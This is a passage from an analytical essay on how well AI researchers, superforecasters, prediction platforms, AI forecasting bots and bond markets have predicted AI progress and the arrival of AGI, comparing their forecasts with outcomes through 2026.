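The date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The change in who received invitations doesn't seem to explain the earlier date, because researchers who had published in the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

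Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date came forward by one year on average. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so those dates couldn't come forward as far. Even so, researchers evidently didn't arrive at their date for human-level AI by adding up careful estimates for the steps toward it.

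The fourth wave surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods from April 2026, therefore still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. It compared the researchers' estimate of 2047 with prediction markets and models of computing power, which pointed to the 2030s. Because the field changes so quickly, a 21-month delay means that a newspaper citing "the latest survey of experts" may be reporting what researchers thought several generations of models ago. Newer forecasts do not always give earlier dates, however. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050, using a different definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century.

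### All tasks and all occupations

In every survey wave in the table, researchers predicted that all occupations would be automated at least 69 years after all tasks. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Both questions excluded aspects of work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

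Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, but the questions differed in small ways. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. 80,000 Hours wonders whether respondents pictured people still working as priests, for example, after machines became better at everything, or hadn't thought carefully.

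A second experiment within the survey varied the form of the question while keeping the forecast event the same. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled view would give matching answers to both. In 2023 the first group reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence after 17 years, and the second after 34.

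The form of the question moved the date by 17 years, more than the whole change between 2022 and 2023. That change was still real, since even the longer of the two figures was shorter than the 37 years that the combined 2022 sample gave.

The researchers' answers are also inconsistent with each other. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2023 gave a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. All tasks include that job, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Different ways of averaging may explain some of the gap, but the question was about the respondents' own job, which they understood best.

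Because of these effects, people can accurately quote the same survey to support different arguments. A developer's lobbyist who wants to calm a legislature can cite 2116, and a fundraiser can cite the 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

### What the researchers got wrong

Grace's team asks about milestones near enough to check as well as distant ones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the early waves of the survey with what happened. He found that the researchers surveyed in 2016 did remarkably well, with dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

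In the 2022 wave, by contrast, nine of the milestones had been reached by the time Alexander wrote, all of them sooner than the researchers expected. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Some had already been reached when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers still expected such a victory in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the researchers had put between four and ten years away.

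Alexander suspects that the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck. He suggests that people without a worked-out view name an interval that seems to fit the problem's difficulty: a few years for something easy, perhaps ten for something harder, and fifty for something that sounds very hard. If they give the same intervals six years later, every predicted date moves back six years. The typical date actually moved back three years, halfway between what fixed dates and fixed intervals would produce. Forecasts made this way can seem insightful when progress happens to match the intervals, but they are wrong when progress speeds up.

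Grading the forecasts requires judgement. Alexander dates AI's ability to write simple Python programs to 2021, while 80,000 Hours dates it to 2023 or 2024. Both dates are earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted, but by very different amounts.

Their largest known miss concerns mathematics. In the December 2024 wave, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after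 the survey, rather than the roughly thirty years researchers had expected. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

This surprise is stronger evidence about the researchers' judgement because it followed the misses of 2022 and was in the same direction. Alone it would be weak evidence, since a median of 2054 does not exclude 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He says he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems whose answers someone already knows and having a new insight. Many researchers may have made the same assumption.

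The direction of these errors is some evidence that the researchers were not talking up their field to win grants or please a sponsor. That motive would have led them to predict breakthroughs too early, but the dates they gave in 2022 and 2024 were much too late.

### Doubts about scaling

Many researchers disagree with the developers about how AGI will come about. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Scaling up means building larger models with more data and computing power, and investors' money largely pays for this.

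The AAAI question concerned only one route to AGI and set no date, so this figure doesn't show that three quarters of experts thought AGI was far off, though critics of the developers often quote it that way. Tech Brew (2025) reported on another survey of AI researchers from the same year, in which 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, again with no date set. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can believe both that AGI will certainly come and that it needs an idea nobody has had yet.

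The opinion of the 76% is also hard to test, because developers keep changing their methods, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. If a system in 2028 met everyone's definition of AGI, one respondent could say that scaling had worked and another that the system had needed something new, and both could claim to have been right. The December 2024 forecast about mathematics was specific enough to test, and it proved wrong.

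Respondents may also have had a stake in the answer. AAAI's members include many people who work on logic, planning and other methods that compete with large models for money and students. If scaling were enough, much of their work would matter less. But they may also see the limits of large models more clearly because they know the alternatives, and the survey provides no way to tell which explanation accounts for their answers. Goldman distinguishes a speaker's testimony from their argument. If a respondent gives a reason why scaling will fail, such as a kind of problem on which larger models do no better, readers can check it against the next model, regardless of who gave it.

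### Who pays for academic research

More than half of the computer-science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley whose funding Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla could trace had received money from large technology companies. Their paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compares the technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They question whether professors are as independent as journalists often present them in stories about AI.

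They argue that such money can influence research and universities without anyone issuing an instruction. It improves the sponsor's image, gives the sponsor a say in university events, and steers researchers towards some questions and away from others. It also helps a company find academics who already agree with it and make them better known. This last effect is a selection effect, so it works even if every professor is sincere.

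The evidence doesn't fully support the comparison with tobacco companies. Tobacco companies paid for research on whether their own product killed people, whereas much of the technology companies' money goes to subjects such as computer vision or databases, which have little to do with AGI forecasts. The four universities are also not typical, because they are rich and have close links to industry. Counting grants can establish that these ties exist, but not whether they changed anyone's opinion.

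Academics depend on industry for more than grants. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures predate ChatGPT and the enormous spending that followed.

The lost computing power may matter more than the grants to a reader who wants an independent assessment. A university group can't build a model of the largest size, and it can study a developer's best models only as far as the developer allows. Industry hiring could bias academic opinion in either direction. Doctoral students have a reason not to offend the companies most likely to hire them, and professors have a reason to consider their students' prospects. But if most people who find scaling exciting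 leave for industry, those who stay will be more sceptical on average, even without any pressure, and an academic consensus against the developers would partly reflect who had left.

Some researchers hold posts in both academia and industry. Yann LeCun was for years both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, and he argued throughout that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, while Meta spent heavily on them. His view clearly didn't follow from his employer's interests, though he also had a rival approach of his own to promote. A reader deciding how much to discount a professor's assessment needs to know about any consulting fees, shares and free computing power, and about the line of research on which the professor's reputation rests.

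Surveys can be used to look for such influence by comparing researchers in industry with those in universities. AI Impacts has done this for one question, the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Both groups gave a median of at least 5%. That is reassuring for this question, because no employer would have wanted its staff to give that answer, but it doesn't show that the two groups agree about when artificial general intelligence will arrive.

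### Whether people who build AI can forecast it

Many readers will object that the focus on independence misses the point, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing when it will reach a given level. Grace and colleagues accept this distinction, describing their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may also know little about the non-technical forces that shape progress. 80,000 Hours adds that people can publish AI papers as specialists in one kind of algorithm without ever thinking about trends across the field.

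The record supports the objection and suggests that it is too mild. Researchers who date a poker victory eight years after it happened don't know the present state of the field outside their own specialty, so their error isn't one of prediction. Ballantyne's warning about judging questions in other people's fields applies within AI too.

Averaging thousands of people's guesses reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. As an invented example, say 1,700 researchers' guesses typically miss by 40 years, some early and some late. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the error by the square root of 1,700, or about 41, leaving roughly one year. But if the researchers also share a habit that makes their guesses 20 years too late, the average will be 20 years too late, however many people reply. The misses of 2022 were all in one direction, so they look much more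 like a shared habit than scattered error.

The surveys are still useful, and Grace's own defence of them does not depend on accurate dates. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI worried about it causing human extinction, and the answers showed that this was false. The surveys also show that a company leader is wrong to say every expert expects AGI within five years, and that a critic is wrong to say no serious scientist expects it soon. Surveying researchers is the right way to check such claims about what they believe. Outsiders can check the arithmetic too, because *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that lets anyone repeat it.

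Changes between waves are also more trustworthy than the dates. Grace's team words its questions almost identically each time, so any bias from the wording largely cancels out when the waves are compared. The 13-year drop after 2022 therefore shows that researchers changed their minds. But the most likely cause was ChatGPT, which anyone could try, so the researchers seem to have learned how far AI had come at about the same time as everyone else.

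## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and markets

If AI researchers are poor at predicting when AI will advance, a reader could turn to people whose predictions have proved accurate on other subjects. In the early 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of that tournament, plus some who did very well on a later public site, Good Judgment Open. Most came from the tournament, and their results stayed good for several years. If they had just been lucky, most would soon have dropped back towards the average.

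### Scoring and combining forecasts

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

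Squaring the error penalizes forecasters, on average, for misstating what they believe, a penalty that a chief executive who announces that AGI is two years away does not face. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.25, and if she declares the event certain, it worsens to 0.30.

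Squaring also explains why combining forecasts helps. If three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens, they score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, an average of 0.22. Their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The average forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them. Many platforms use the median instead, because one absurd answer has little effect on it. Metaculus uses a median for yes-or-no questions and gives recent forecasts more weight.

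Another way to combine opinions is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 such studies, dated between 2014 and 2024, on the future of AI. Anonymity keeps famous participants from dominating, but the revised answers are no longer independent because the experts have seen the group's.

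A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so nobody can yet score one about 2050. AGI can also arrive only once. If someone gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and it does, their score of 0.64 is bad, but one result isn't enough to tell poor judgement from bad luck. Forecasters therefore have to be judged on their scores on other questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

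The largest attempt to build such a record for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. LEAP surveys the same people every month, while Grace's surveys draw a new sample each time, so with LEAP it is easier to tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions for comparison.

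Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They made up about 6% of the experts, too few to move a median much. Forecasts also barely differed between professions. In the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about 20. This is some evidence that people's views on AI don't simply follow their employers' interests. But three quarters of the industry group worked outside these five companies, so the comparisons could have missed a slant confined to those companies' staff.

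The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

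The 2050 estimate is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. A panellist who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Their overall probability would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The definition is also somewhat unclear. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the standard as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is harder than being better than 90% of professionals.

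The panel now expects AI to have a larger impact than it did before. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology like electricity. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. On these questions the superforecasters were no more cautious than the experts, and sometimes less so, despite their reputation for scepticism about AI.

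### When the panel is its own judge

Under LEAP's rule, AGI exists once more than half of the panellists say it does. The answer therefore does not depend on a narrow test that a machine might pass without being generally intelligent, and the institute can score the question even if there is never an agreed way to measure AGI.

However, the rule means that panellists are forecasting when their colleagues will say AGI exists. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks colleagues will deny it until 2045, should answer 2045. One who expects an impressive product to convince colleagues too early should give a date earlier than their own estimate for AGI. The institute has planned its monthly surveys only through 2028, so a forecast that runs to 2100 also depends on who would be on the panel decades from now.

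An earlier LEAP question shows how such answers can mislead. The panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the institute hadn't asked for that probability. It had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

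A share of votes differs from a chance of winning. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if they think "rapid" has almost no chance of coming first. Even asking about the panel's overall verdict would not have revealed the experts' own views. In one of titotal's examples, a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and she expects the panel to call progress rapid 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

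After hearing from both critics, the institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design by saying that they can score a prediction about the panel in 2030 but not a private belief about progress, and that the report's main findings rested on other evidence. Both points are fair, but rewording the report could not recover what respondents had meant. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the three-and-a-half-page question. titotal suggested asking separately for the personal belief and the prediction about the panel. Wave 8's AGI question did ask for a probability, but still one about the panel's verdict.

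### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus, which anyone can join, specifies tests for AGI instead of relying on a panel's opinion. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a Turing test and assemble a model car. The system must also score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a broad academic exam, with an average of at least 90%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

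A copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system*, specifies the model car as a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, and allows judges and contestants in the Turing test to exchange images and audio as well as text. The tests make the question easier to settle, but someone has to run them. A developer could have a system capable of passing all four and never run the model-car test. It is also unclear whether every forecaster is using these criteria rather than a personal idea of AGI.

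The forecasts have changed considerably. In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported on a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests and doesn't require robotics. The median forecast was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than users had predicted in 2020. By mid-2026, Metaculus users expected such a system in September 2027. Forecasts for the main question have also moved in both directions, and the table shows the most recent dates.

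| When forecasters answered | Median date for general AI | Middle half of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast date moved two and a half years closer in about nine months. The new date was well within the earlier range, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other, but a headline that gives only the median makes the forecast seem much firmer than it is. The number of participants also matters. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI over the years, while 28 estimated how many Americans would have jobs five years after AGI.

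Prominent individual forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction as the platform. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compared successive forecasts by researchers and company leaders. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several, along with Metaculus, moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. They were reacting to the same product releases, and often to each other, so their revisions were far from independent. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, also observes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since their current estimate should already include any change they expect.

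### Whether skill at politics carries over

Superforecasters earned their name by accurately answering questions such as whether a government would fall within the year. Such questions have many precedents, and the forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so they can improve their methods. AGI has no close precedent, and LEAP's panellists may wait decades to learn whether their forecasts about it were right.

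One of those habits, favoring the status quo, may do harm when forecasting AI. Metaculus tells its own forecasting programs that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome", because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice about wars and elections, since most governments don't fall in a given year, but it produces dates that are consistently too late in a field where performance doubles every few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a forecasting anomaly in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than the specialists had.

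The superforecasters' training still has some value. They know how to break a question into parts, look for past cases and avoid claiming certainty, and company leaders often do none of these. In Wave 8, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was only three years from the experts', despite the groups' very different backgrounds. That could mean that different methods give similar dates, or that both groups had little evidence and settled on a year around the middle of the century.

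### Asking an AI to forecast AI

A reader can now get a forecast from an AI forecaster instead of recruiting people. An AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that makes it search for evidence, consider several approaches and combine the results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one how likely the rate of colds in the US was to halve by 2040. It estimated 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

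In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a small real difference could go undetected.

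Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams, which have been more accurate in experiments. The institute had acknowledged that it was extrapolating from 2024 and that the extrapolation became less reliable over time.

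Good Judgment also suspected copying. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and shows entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In earlier results, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August. None, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten the price, after allowing for the few that would appear to by luck. This result doesn't favour the humans, but it suggests that the market questions are a poor way to distinguish forecasting skill from copying the price.

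Metaculus runs a contest that avoids both problems by collecting new human forecasts each season and hiding them from the AI systems. The table gives the average score of a team of ten leading bots against a team of professional human forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bots' score against humans |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
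| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant, although the four highest individual scores still belonged to humans. This contest considerably weakens Good Judgment's objections, at least for questions that resolve within a few months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled human forecaster who thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete, now thinks it is close. He works with one of the AI forecasting companies but still describes the tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict contests.

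Most AI forecasters run on the developers' own models, which is a problem for a reader who wants independence from the developers, however accurate the forecasts are. The best of Metaculus's in-house bots in spring 2026 used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the next best used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who asks such a system when AGI will arrive gets a forecast from a product of one of the companies with the largest stake in the answer.

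This can matter even if nobody has tampered with the model. Models learn from a public record full of company leaders' predictions, and a bot that searches the news for evidence about AGI will find more of them. The bot also has no access to the developers' unreleased systems. Putting the same question to bots built on rival companies' models would help to expose a slant peculiar to one company, but not a slant in the text that all of the models were trained on. Alexander also admits to discounting forecasts he didn't like. Two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty he hopes for, which would slow AI development, and he decided that the question was outside their competence.

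### Markets and the interest rate

People who bet money have a reason to be right, and those who are usually wrong run out of money. But prediction markets are badly suited to distant events. If a safe investment pays 4% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth only 58 cents today, unless the market pays interest on the stake. A price of 58 cents could therefore mean that bettors are certain the event will happen. Alexander adds that bettors exploit differences between a question's exact wording and its obvious meaning, and AGI questions have many such differences.

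Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked instead at a much bigger market in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The initials stand for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They argued that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

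r = ρ + γg + x,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly risk of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, γ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. The three economists found that countries with faster expected growth did tend to have higher real rates. Since long-term rates in early 2023 were low, they concluded that markets were not expecting AGI of either kind within about 30 years.

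The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain of AGI. Suppose, under the same assumptions, that AGI would raise growth to 30% a year from the tenth year onwards. If investors were sure of this, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 22% a year. If they gave it a 50% chance, the rate would be only 5.3%, and with a 20% chance it would be 3.7%. A bond is worth almost nothing to its owner if everyone becomes extremely rich, so its price depends mostly on the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive. The figures are almost the same if AGI causes extinction instead of a boom. A one-in-five chance of AGI would therefore add less than one percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing and central-bank policy.

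Some critics doubt that bond traders have thought about AGI. Chow and his co-authors replied that anyone who has can profit by betting on higher rates, and that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, even if AGI hasn't arrived. The bet is risky, though, because rates can stay low for years first. Another objection is that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI would save more, which would push rates down even if AGI were close.

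Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, that means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast abundance less likely. If each release had persuaded investors that AGI was near, one would expect yields to rise. But the period contained few major releases, and yields can also fall because traders had expected a more impressive AI model.

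## Forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasts of AGI itself can't be checked yet, but many forecasts of smaller advances can, such as predictions of how well AI would do on a mathematics test by the end of 2025. Comparing these with the results shows which groups predicted AI progress better, at least over a few years.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They argued in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

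Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the small gap between the best and worst groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
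| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group thought any of the four results more likely than not. The experts came closer, giving an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%.

Experts may have forecast AI more accurately because people expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which makes them look well informed when the field is moving fast. On the climate questions, the experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts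 were further off.

The experts were also an unusual sample. According to a passage from the full report, quoted by a reader in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meeting. Many people in that movement worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

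Experts have not always been better at forecasting AI, either. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021 and a follow-up for 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated it even more.

In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events or slow changes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat extending the trend. This is useful to a reader who doesn't know whom to trust, since anyone can extend a trend line from public data.

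### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

People who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it did better on some of the same kinds of question. The research group Epoch AI and two other organisations scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. The publication AI Digest had recruited them, mostly through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

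| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level before | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
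| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark medians were mostly close. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI's model o3 had raised the record from 2% to 24%. The forecasters were wrong about Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They seem to have made a similar mistake about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" in 2025, and it did. Some suspicion is reasonable, but these forecasters probably overestimated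 how much companies would hide bad news.

The forecasters did worst on revenue. Some may have confused annualised revenue, which is a recent month's income multiplied by twelve, with income for the whole year. The starting figure was also out of date. Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, the growth most of them expected would have brought revenue to about $19 billion at most. But revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. So the forecasters, who were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

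### Todd's comparison

The longest list of recent forecasts comes from Todd, who in October 2026 compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so his own forecasts were among those he scored.

Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026. That was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier.

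Most forecasts of time horizon were also too low. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected the best model to reach three hours, at 80% success, by the end of 2026, but a model did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable predictions in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, were coming true at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. But even in that scenario, the largest company earned much less by September 2026 than Anthropic actually did. Most forecasters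 also expected people to be using AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, six to 18 months would have been a pretty good forecast.

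He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to keep rising by about the same number of percentage points. If a score had just doubled from 2% to 4%, he expected the same amount of progress later on to take it from 10% to about 12%, when it might take it to 20%.

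Epoch AI's group gave a higher median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 than Todd gave for a year later, and Todd was more optimistic than most LEAP panellists. On this test, the keen amateurs in Epoch AI's group were right and the LEAP panel, which was chosen for its expertise, was far too low, although 80,000 Hours counts it as a weakness when forecasters join a group because they are keen on AI.

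### Company leaders and sceptics

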